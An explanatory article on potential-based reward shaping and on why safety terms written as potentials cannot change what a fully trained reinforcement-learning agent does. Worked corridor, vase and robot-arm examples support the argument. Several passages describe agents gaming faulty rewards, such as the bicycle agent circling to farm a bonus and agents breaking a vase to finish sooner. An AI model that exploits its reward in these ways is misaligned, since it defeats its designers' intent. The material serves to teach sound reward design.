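# Potential-based reward shaping and safety terms: what the invariance guarantee allows

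## Why terms are added to a reward, and what a safety term is for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it receives more reward over time. The designer needs to know how to score the job but doesn't need to know how to do it.

Designers often add further terms to that score. Some are hints that speed up learning, and adding them is called reward shaping. Others are safety terms, which are meant to discourage harm. One kind of hint, potential-based reward shaping, is mathematically guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best for the job. Designers want this property in a hint, but in a safety term it can be useful or defeat the purpose, depending on what the term is for.

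### Tasks, policies and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ below 1. A policy gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these ideas with a corridor of five squares. The agent stands on one of the three inner squares and can step up or down. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the agent enters either end square. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing.

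The return is the discounted sum of rewards. The reward for the first move counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always step down", the return is 1 from the square next to the goal, 0.9 from the middle square, and 0.81 from the square above that. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s. Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, so these returns are also the values of the three squares under that policy.

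An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Stepping down is optimal here. An agent on the middle square that first steps up and then turns round still reaches the goal, but two moves later, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729 instead of 0.9. The discount causes this loss, since with γ = 1 both routes would return 1. A discount closer to 1 reduces the loss from delay. In another of Murphy's examples, with γ = 0.99, an agent that collects a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84.

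### Rewards that come too rarely

In a corridor this short, even random steps soon reach the goal. In most interesting tasks, they are less likely to. Murphy uses the term sparse reward for a task in which almost every state and action earns zero, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach the goal.

The physicist Jette Randløv faced a version of the problem in the 1990s, when her group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reported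 that the agents needed about 500 falls on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. She attributed this partly to the very sparse feedback. If the agent turns the handlebars a little to one side, then to the other, then back, and the bicycle falls, the punishment doesn't show which turn was the mistake, and the agent can only find out through many more falls.

Randløv also saw an advantage in sparse feedback. The designer has to know only which states are good and which are bad, and the agent can find solutions that no human knows. Each hint reduces this advantage a little, because it contains the designer's own idea of how to do the job.

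Designers add hints anyway, because an agent without them may never learn. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the field's central obstacles.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) moved from balancing to a harder task, in which the agent had to keep its balance while riding to a particular place. An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never reach the goal by luck, so they added a bonus for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away.

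The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote their account of the result. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It received the bonus on the side of each circle where the bicycle was heading towards the goal, and no penalty on the side where it was heading away. Every lap therefore increased the total reward, and there was no limit on the number of laps.

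Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a bicycle that moves along a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If a bonus of 3 is added for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. With enough round trips, the total exceeds any reward the bicycle could get for reaching the goal.

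Discounting does not fix this mistake. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, examined it in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal square. Their faulty bonus rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise an increase. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares, taking six actions per round trip including the turns, collects a discounted total of about 2.0, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. They trained 20 agents with a bonus of this kind, and none learned the task.

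In the bicycle case, the learning algorithm worked correctly. It found a policy that scored well under the reward it was given, but the bonus had changed which policies scored well. Any added term carries this risk, because it can affect what the agent learns to do as well as how fast it learns.

The fix is to subtract as much reward for moving back as the bonus adds for moving forward. In Klassen's example, a round trip gains 3 going forward and loses 3 going back, so its total reward is −2, the same as without the added terms. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalized this idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They proved that adding terms built from differences of a potential, a number assigned to each state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

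### The vase and the omelette

A hint that changes the agent's final behaviour has gone wrong. With harm, the final behaviour may be the very thing that needs changing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The robot's reward covers cleaning but has no term for vases. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want. The designer could add a term for vases, but nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), for example, a robot that carries a box across a room should also avoid scratching the furniture and bumping into people. A list may be enough for an agent in a narrow setting. For an agent that works in many settings, researchers have looked for a general term that discourages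 disruption of any kind.

A term that penalizes disruption in general also penalizes disruption that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two cases. In one, the agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, the agent has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can reach B without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The designer wants a term that penalizes breaking the vase but not breaking the eggs.

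Murphy's discount figures can show how one term might deter an agent from breaking a vase but still let it break eggs for an omelette. Suppose the path through the vase takes 15 steps and the path around it takes 17. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the returns are 0.86 and 0.84, so the agent breaks the vase for a gain of less than 0.02. Suppose also that the return is 0.86 for making the omelette and 0 for leaving the eggs alone. If any irreversible breakage now takes 0.1 off the return, the path through the vase drops to 0.76, below the 0.84 for the detour, so the agent goes around. The return for the omelette also drops to 0.76, but this is still well above 0, so the agent breaks the eggs.

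Krakovna and colleagues give this reasoning for an impact penalty, a safety term that penalizes the agent according to how far the world departs from a baseline. The penalty itself does not distinguish the intended effect on the eggs from the unintended effect on the vase. The size of the task reward does, so the result depends on the designer getting the scale right. If the path around the vase were 28 steps long, its return would fall to 0.75, and the agent would accept the 0.1 penalty and walk through the vase.

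A hard constraint avoids this kind of trade-off, but it can also forbid the task the agent is meant to do. Krakovna and colleagues consider the rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. A broken vase or egg can't be restored, so the rule protects the vase but also forbids making an omelette, however large the reward. They think constraints work well where the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general criterion for side effects.

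### Three jobs for a safety term

A designer who adds a safety term may be after any of three things, and they call for different constructions.

A safety term is added to change what the trained agent does. In the standard example, a vase stands in the agent's path, and the optimal policy for the task reward goes straight through it. More training or a better algorithm only makes the agent break the vase more reliably, so the safety term has to make a different policy optimal. A term that is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged cannot do this, and a fully trained agent will still break the vase.

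**Reducing harm while the agent is still learning.** The reward for Randløv's balancing agent worked as intended. It punished falling, and the trained agent stayed upright. But the agent fell 500 times while learning. In a simulation those falls used computing time, and on a real bicycle they would damage the bicycle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats harm during learning as a separate problem, called safe exploration.

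One of the grids that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used has the same structure. A line of lava with a single gap lies between the agent and the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The optimal policy already avoids the lava, but an untrained agent has not yet learned to. In a case like this, the designer is satisfied with the optimal policy and welcomes a guarantee that the added term will not change it. But as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, leaving the optimal policy unchanged does not ensure that the agent avoids dangerous states while it learns.

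Some safety requirements are meant to hold however much task reward the agent could gain by breaking them. A penalty can't ensure this, because a large enough gain will outweigh any finite penalty. That may be acceptable when the harm is a broken vase, but few designers would accept it for a robot that can save time by running into people. Such a requirement has to be kept separate from the reward. The usual model is a constrained MDP, which treats the harm as a separate cost and requires the expected return of that cost to stay under a limit. The agent maximises the task reward only among the policies that meet the limit.

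Two questions usually settle what kind of safety problem a designer has. The first is whether an agent trained to perfection on the task reward alone would still do the harm. If it wouldn't, the problem lies in training. If it would, the second question is whether the designer would accept the harm for any amount of task reward. A penalty is suitable if so, and a constraint if not. The answers can differ between harms in the same application. A household robot that learns in the home can break vases both during and after training, and the people in the house need firmer protection than the vases do. Krakovna and colleagues note that machine-learning research had mostly studied side effects as a matter of safe exploration, although a badly specified reward also produces them after training.

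The right construction depends on what the term is for. A designer first needs to know how to write a term that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, and whether a safety term in that form can change anything. The next questions are how to use such a term during training, including with potentials that change as the agent learns, and how to handle several objectives or a hard limit. If the trained agent has to behave differently, the designer must give up the guarantee and design a penalty that changes the optimum, using past experiments as a guide. In either case, the last step is to check that the code has the property claimed for it.

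## How to write a reward term that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged

To turn a potential Φ(s) into a reward term, the designer adds an extra reward each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s':

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The shaping term adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential function Φ, as long as the task and the term meet a few conditions. They also proved that no other form of added term leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every task.

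### A bonus that fails and a potential that works

A corridor has two squares, "far" and "near", followed by a goal. The agent starts on the far square. Stepping from the near square into the goal earns 4 and ends the episode, and every other move earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal returns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and stepping back and forth forever returns 0.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for stepping from far to near but no penalty for stepping back, the same mistake as in the bicycle experiment. The direct route now returns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. An agent that steps back and forth forever collects the bonus on every other move, starting with the first, and its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. This is higher than the return from the direct route, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

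If the bonus is replaced with a potential of 1 on the near square and 0 on the far square and at the goal, stepping from far to near earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one move later, so the round trip adds 0. On the direct route, the agent gets 0.9 for the first move and 4 − 1 = 3 for the second, which is discounted to 2.7. The total is 3.6, the same as with no added term.

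The shaping term still gives the agent a hint, because the agent gets a positive reward on its first move towards the goal, when the task reward alone would have given it nothing.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let the agent visit the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards for its first three moves are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next, so after T moves the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term, called the boundary term, shrinks to zero in a run that never ends, because γ^T does and Φ is bounded. The shaping rewards of an endless run therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), whichever path the agent took.

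Gravity follows the same pattern, since the work needed to lift something depends on the two heights and not on the route between them. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalises the analogy by defining a version of calculus that includes the discount factor, in which F is the gradient of Φ.

A value is an average of returns. If every run from s loses the same amount Φ(s), then so does the average, and for every policy

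V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V' is the value under the shaped reward. It makes no difference whether chance enters through the environment or through the policy. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, confirm that optimality survives for policies that choose their actions at random.

Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the optimum. When two policies start from the same state, shaping subtracts the same number from both returns, so the gap between them stays the same. On the near square of the corridor, the direct route's return drops from 4 to 3 and the endless loop's from 0 to −1, which leaves the gap at 4. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

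Without discounting, a loop earns no shaping reward. People sometimes explain the theorem this way, but Bahrpeyma notes that the claim is too strong in general. A round trip that starts on the near square earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. If the near square had a potential of −1 instead, the same trip would earn +0.19, but the agent still wouldn't gain by looping. Looping forever would collect 1 in total, the same amount it would get at once by stepping straight into the goal. The agent can choose when to receive the shaping reward, but it can't change the discounted total.

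There is another way to prove the result, which will be needed for what follows. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the optimal policy, these Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s', a')]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and take it away again within the maximum:

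Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a given state, so the same actions remain optimal.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives the invariance result from the expected number of visits to each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. Each visit to a state s is either the start of an episode or an arrival from a previous move. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) for each departure from s and adds Φ(s) for each arrival, with the same discount on both. These terms cancel except for those from the starting states, which no policy can influence.

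### What can break it

The discount factor γ in the shaping term has to be the one the agent is trained with. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, mentions that practitioners sometimes omit γ and use Φ(s') − Φ(s). Compared with the correct form, this adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') on every move, a small reward for being in a high-potential state.

If the agent in the corridor can also stand still and the potential of the near square is raised to 5, omitting the discount from the shaping term changes the optimal behaviour. The first step then earns 5 and standing still earns 0, so waiting on the near square forever returns 5. Going on to the goal returns only 5 + 0.9 × (4 − 5) = 4.1, so the agent waits. With the discount included, standing still loses 0.5 per move, and these losses reduce the return from waiting forever to 0. The direct route returns 3.6, so the agent goes to the goal, as it would without shaping.

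In endless runs, the guarantee requires the boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) to vanish, and it may not if Φ is unbounded. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can walk left or right forever with zero task reward. Let Φ be 1 at the start, 0 everywhere to the left, and larger by a factor of 1/0.9 with each square to the right. Each step right earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × Φ(s)/0.9 − Φ(s) = 0. The first step left earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and later steps left earn 0. Shaping therefore makes walking right better by 1, although the two directions were equally good under the task reward. This can't happen with finitely many states, and Φ has to grow exponentially for it to happen at all. A potential that grows in proportion to distance walked is fine, because γ^T shrinks faster than the distance grows.

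The condition on how an episode ends is the most likely to cause trouble, because most training runs in episodes and shaping leaves a boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the return whenever an episode stops. The agent's actions affect when and in which state the episode stops, so this term can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two end states. The agent earns 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so it should choose the second. But the designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential and with γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent wrongly chooses the first. It would do so for any γ above about 0.1.

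The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move instead. He explains that this fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end, and the leftover then comes from that step.

Under the zero rule, the agent's last step in the corridor brings a shaping reward of −1, just as it succeeds. This can look wrong to a designer, who would naturally give the goal the highest potential. The negative reward is needed to make the sum of the shaping rewards come out right. In general, the last step offsets the shaping rewards accumulated along the way, whether rising potentials made them positive or falling potentials made them negative.

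Grześ shows that in undiscounted tasks the end states may share any constant potential, because every policy then receives the same leftover shaping reward. Klassen states that these tasks also require every policy to eventually reach an end state. When γ is below 1, even a shared nonzero constant can change which policy is optimal, because it is multiplied by γ^T, which is larger for an agent that finishes sooner.

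If training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of moves and the learner treats the cut-off as the end of the task, the state where the episode stops needs zero potential in that episode. It can keep its usual potential in other episodes. If the learner instead treats the cut-off as an interruption and adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed, the potential doesn't need to be set to zero, because the estimate already contains −Φ(s_T).

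*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes a similar common mistake, adding a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this leaves optimal behaviour unchanged because it amounts to shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. In an episodic task, it can change optimal behaviour because that potential isn't zero when the episode ends. An extra 1 per move adds 10 to the discounted return of an agent that wanders the corridor forever, but only 1.9 to that of an agent that heads for the goal.

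The leftover potential can mislead several agents at once. Grześ analyses a two-player game that ends after two moves with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome creates a new equilibrium there, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone.

### What the converse rules out

If an added term can't be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then for some choice of transition probabilities and task reward, the policies that are optimal with the term added are not optimal for the original task. The term may still be harmless in a particular task.

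In the corridor, whether the bonus of 1 changes the optimal behaviour depends on the value of the goal. If the goal is worth 4, the bonus makes the agent loop forever. If the goal is worth 5, the direct route returns 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which beats the 5.26 for looping, so the bonus is harmless. A designer who knows that the goal is worth 5 can keep the bonus, but without knowing the goal's value, they have no guarantee that the bonus leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

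A result from Jenner and colleagues helps explain the converse. They prove that a bounded term must come from a potential if it adds up to the same total along all endless runs from the same state. So a bounded term that doesn't come from a potential gives different totals, say 2 and 1, on some pair of runs from the same state. If an agent has to choose between those runs and the task reward favours the second by 0.5, it should take the second, but the added term puts the first ahead by 0.5.

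If a reward term comes from a potential, its discounted total is the same along any two routes of two moves each that have the same start and end states. A term whose totals differ therefore does not come from a potential. The naive bonus in the corridor fails this test because going from the far square to the near square and back collects 1, while standing still on the far square for two moves collects 0. The term built from a potential of 1 on the near square gives 0 for both routes.

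The original proof that only potentials are safe assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the task works, so the agent might even be able to jump from any state to any other. Almost all designers know more than that. Someone building a grid task may be unsure where the walls are but will know that the agent can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues showed that this kind of knowledge doesn't make other terms safe. Potentials remain the only safe choice as long as, wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions that lead to each.

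Knowing the actual transition probabilities helps in finding terms that leave optimal behaviour unchanged. Grześ notes that in a continuing task, a term has this property if its expected value is the same for every state and action, which depends on those probabilities. Researchers have since described wider classes of such terms, which rest on similar further assumptions.

### Shaping as a head start

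Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct it after every action. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s'. It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', a'). The table needs initial values, often all zeros.

Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One receives shaping rewards and starts with values of, say, zero. The other receives no shaping rewards, but each of its starting values is higher by Φ(s). Suppose both have the same experiences in the corridor, where the near square has a potential of 1, and both correct their estimates by half the error each time.

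On the move from far to near, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.9 where its estimate was 0, so it raises the estimate by 0.45. The other learner receives no reward, but its table already values the near square at 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted over one step, so it also raises its estimate by 0.45. If both then step back, each has an error of −0.595. Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections always match, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s).

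Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Examples include always taking the action with the highest value, and taking it most of the time with an occasional random action. Under these rules, the two learners behave identically. This helps explain the guarantee, because the potential acts as a first guess about the values, and its influence disappears with enough experience.

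Wiewiora concluded that for a task with a manageable number of states, the designer might as well write the potential into the table and skip the shaping rewards. The equivalence fails when the rule for choosing actions depends on the absolute size of the Q-values and, as Müller and Kudenko note, when the potential changes during learning. Bahrpeyma also cautions against assuming it for neural networks, which have no table to fill in. In such cases, shaping rewards may still be the practical way to supply the guess.

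### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential over states can express "this is a good place to be". It can't directly express "turn left here". In 2003 Wiewiora and two colleagues extended the method to potentials over pairs of a state and an action. In the version called look-ahead advice, the added term is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the action that the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains at the start is −Φ(s, a), and this depends on the agent's first action. The learned values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so different actions in the same state lose different amounts.

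On the near square of the corridor, stepping forward is worth 4 and stepping back is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. If the designer recommends the forward step by giving it a potential of 1 and every other state-action pair a potential of 0, the learned values are 3 for forward and 3.24 for back. An agent that picks the action with the higher learned value then steps back, even though the advice was correct. To avoid this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q-value plus Φ(s, a), which restores the values to 4 and 3.24. State potentials need no such correction because they shift the values of all actions in a state equally.

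### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any bounded Φ that meets the end-of-episode condition, including a useless one. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V*, which in the corridor is 3.6 on the far square and 4 on the near square. Stepping forward then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, entering the goal earns 4 − 4 = 0, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76. Every optimal action earns zero on average and every other action earns less, so the agent no longer has to look beyond its next move. Parr similarly notes that value iteration, a planning method that recomputes all the values in repeated sweeps, needs only one sweep with this potential.

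A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so the practical advice is to approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell approximated it in a grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, so a reasonable guess at the value of a square is minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that amount.

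In a harder grid, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was an estimate of the work left, −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is about how many moves it would take to reach the goal directly and n is how many of the five stages the agent has completed. The 0.5 allows for the agent being, on average, halfway to its next target.

A good potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential V* in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. With initial Q-values of zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took a while to settle. With initial values of 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps.

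If all the Q-values start at the same number Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its total reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is 1, even an optimal action's reward is below this threshold, so its estimate falls and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. When Q₀ is −1, the reward for a slightly bad action can exceed this threshold, and the agent keeps repeating whichever such action it tried first.

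Scaling up the potential doesn't solve this and can cause a new problem at the goal. If the near square in the corridor had a potential of 6, the agent would receive 4 − 6 = −2 when it first reached the goal. The optimal policy would be unchanged, but an agent that had just started learning would treat the goal as a place to avoid.

Shaping can also mislead a learner when its improvements are small. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to 50.5 earns 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, so the learner is slightly penalised for improving. Müller and Kudenko reduce this effect by making the potential grow exponentially, so that even a modest improvement outweighs the discount.

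They propose shifting the potential to cancel the mismatch with the starting values. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states raises the reward by b for every move that doesn't reach an end state, and the designer can choose b to fit. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Each step gave a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. Of the shifts they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty for each step, gave the best policies.

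The shift causes a problem at the end of the episode, where the potential must stay at zero. In a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, cancelling the penalty lowered every ordinary potential by about 20, so any ending brought a shaping reward of about 20, even reaching the 250-step limit. Some agents got stuck returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. Their training runs either succeeded very quickly or didn't succeed at all within 250,000 steps.

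## Whether a safety term can change behaviour in this form

A potential-based safety term that meets the theorem's conditions can't change what a fully trained agent does, however low a potential the designer assigns to states with broken vases or injured people.

### The vase and the refund

The figures in this example are invented. An agent stands at a fork with two routes to a goal worth 10, and it can't turn back once it has chosen. The short route takes two moves, the first of which breaks a vase. The long route takes four moves and breaks nothing. With γ = 0.9, the short route returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long one returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The task reward has no term for vases, so the optimal policy takes the short route and breaks the vase.

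If the designer adds a plain penalty of 3 for breaking it, the short route returns 9 − 3 = 6 and the agent goes round. Any penalty above 1.71, the difference between the two routes' original returns, would be enough.

Suppose the designer instead uses a potential, with Φ = −3 in every state where the vase is broken and 0 everywhere else, including the end of the episode. The move that breaks the vase earns 0.9 × (−3) − 0 = −2.7. The move into the goal earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − (−3) = 3, which is discounted to 2.7 at the start because it comes one move later. The two amounts cancel, so the short route still returns 9 and the agent still breaks the vase.

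| Safety term | Short route (breaks vase) | Long route | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7.29 | short route |
| Plain penalty of 3 | 6 | 7.29 | long route |
| Φ = −3 while broken, 0 at the end | 9 | 7.29 | short route |
| Φ = −3 while broken, also at the end | 6.57 | 7.29 | long route |

Making the potential stronger or more accurate doesn't help. With Φ = −300, the agent loses 270 and gets 270 back. The guarantee holds for good and useless potentials alike, so a potential that marks every danger correctly deters a trained agent no more than a random one does.

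The agent recovers the penalty even if the episode never ends. If the vase stays broken, every later move starts and ends at a potential of −3 and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. Discounted back to the start, these rewards also add up to 2.7, and the first seven make up more than half of that total. If the agent could mend the vase, it would get the rest at once.

Jenner and colleagues prove that an added term preserves the optimal policies for every task reward only if every policy is optimal under the term alone. This is because every policy is optimal in a task where all rewards are zero, and the added term has to keep it that way. If the safety term were the agent's only reward, an agent that smashed every vase would therefore score the same as one that smashed none, so no choice of potential can make the agent prefer one to the other.

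The same holds for single decisions. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. Shaping lowers both by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same for every action and every policy, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out. At the fork, breaking the vase is better than going round by 1.71, with or without the potential.

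### A penalty in disguise

In the last row of the table, the designer leaves the potential at −3 when the episode ends with a broken vase. The last move then earns only 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 in shaping reward, or 0.27 after discounting. The short route returns 9 − 2.7 + 0.27 = 6.57, and the agent goes round the vase.

The potential-based safety term appears to work only because of the boundary term, 0.81 × (−3) = −2.43, which the agent receives only if the vase is broken at the end. This amounts to a penalty of 2.7 for entering the goal with a broken vase.

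A designer may well want such a penalty, but one reason to write it explicitly is that somebody may later notice the nonzero potential at the end of the episode, recognise it as a well-known mistake and correct it. The correction would restore the invariance guarantee but remove the protection for the vase.

A penalty at the end can also make the agent avoid finishing. Suppose the goal is worth only 2, the agent has already broken the vase by accident, and it can stand still. Finishing now earns 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. Standing still earns 0.3 per move, which adds up to 3 over an endless run, so the agent never finishes. If it had instead received a plain penalty when the vase broke, that penalty would no longer affect its choice, and it would go on to the goal.

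Some researchers leave the final potential in place on purpose. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the agent gets no reward until it reaches a goal, so all failed episodes have the same return, however close the agent came to the goal. A nonzero final potential makes these returns differ, which gives the agent a lasting incentive to explore towards the goal. The method risks changing the optimal policy in order to speed up learning.

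### A test with loops

Most safety terms aren't written as potentials, so a designer needs a way to tell whether a given term is covered by the guarantee. Without discounting, the reward that the term adds around any loop must sum to zero (Brown University course slides, 2024).

That rule fails with discounting because, as in the corridor, a potential-based term can then give a nonzero reward on each lap. Suppose a square with Φ = −3 is next to one with Φ = 0. Standing still on the first square for one move gives 0.3, and stepping to the neighbour and back gives 3 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 0.57. Because these loops take different numbers of moves, we compare their totals when the agent repeats each one forever. If a lap of n moves gives L, the total is L/(1 − γⁿ), which is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for standing still and 0.57/0.19 = 3 for stepping back and forth.

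The test is whether, for each state s, every loop through s gives the same discounted total when repeated forever. If the totals agree, they equal −Φ(s), so the test also gives the potential.

If every move in the task belongs to some loop, a term that passes this test at every state is potential-based. For any move from s to s', repeating a loop that contains it gives a total of −Φ(s) starting from s and −Φ(s') starting from s'. The first total is F for the move plus the second total discounted by γ, because the second starts one move later. So −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s'), which rearranges to F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

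A test that looks only at loops can miss a penalty for irreversible harm. If nobody can mend the vase, no loop contains the move that breaks it. A plain penalty of 3 on that move would therefore pass the test, since the term adds 0 over every loop before or after the break. The designer also has to check one-way moves, using the potentials on either side. Here both potentials are 0, so the term should add 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for the breaking move. It adds −3, so it fails. The same test covers the end of an episode if the end is treated as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward.

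*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly argues that a one-time bonus can change which runs score best, even though an agent can't collect it more than once.

Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for every move that ends on a hazardous square, and it starts on a safe square next to one. If it stands still for ever, its total penalty is 0, but if it steps in and out for ever, it is penalised on every other move, starting with the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, that total is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. The totals differ, so the penalty isn't potential-based and can change the optimal policy.

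*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) adds a term of this kind for that reason. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target near two pillars, whose size and exact position it could not observe. With a collision penalty as the only safety term, leaving a wide gap earns no more reward than leaving a narrow one, and every step is penalised, so the best path skims the pillar. Hao added a penalty for each step within 80 mm of a pillar's surface, proportional to the square of how far the arm has intruded into that zone.

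The term is named after the artificial potential fields used in robotics, but it penalises the arm by the field's value at each step rather than by the difference between two steps, so it fails the loop test. At 40 mm from the surface, the arm receives a quarter of the full penalty per step. With the discount of 0.99 that Hao used, staying there forever gives a total discounted penalty of 25 times the full penalty, while moving out of the zone and back on alternate steps gives about 12.4 times. If the same field were used as a negative potential in the shaping formula, leaving the zone would cancel the penalty for entering it, and the best path would skim the pillar again.

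The field changed the trained behaviour when it was applied as a penalty at each step. The arm kept at least 47.9 mm from the pillars, compared with 9.6 mm without the term, and its path was about 19% longer. Hao then widened the pillars from the training radius of 30 mm to as much as 55 mm. The arm still reached the target without a collision more than 88% of the time, whereas without the term the rate fell below 10% at the largest radius. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger, instead of adding the term, produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. This is to be expected, because a collision penalty of any size is zero until the arm touches a pillar.

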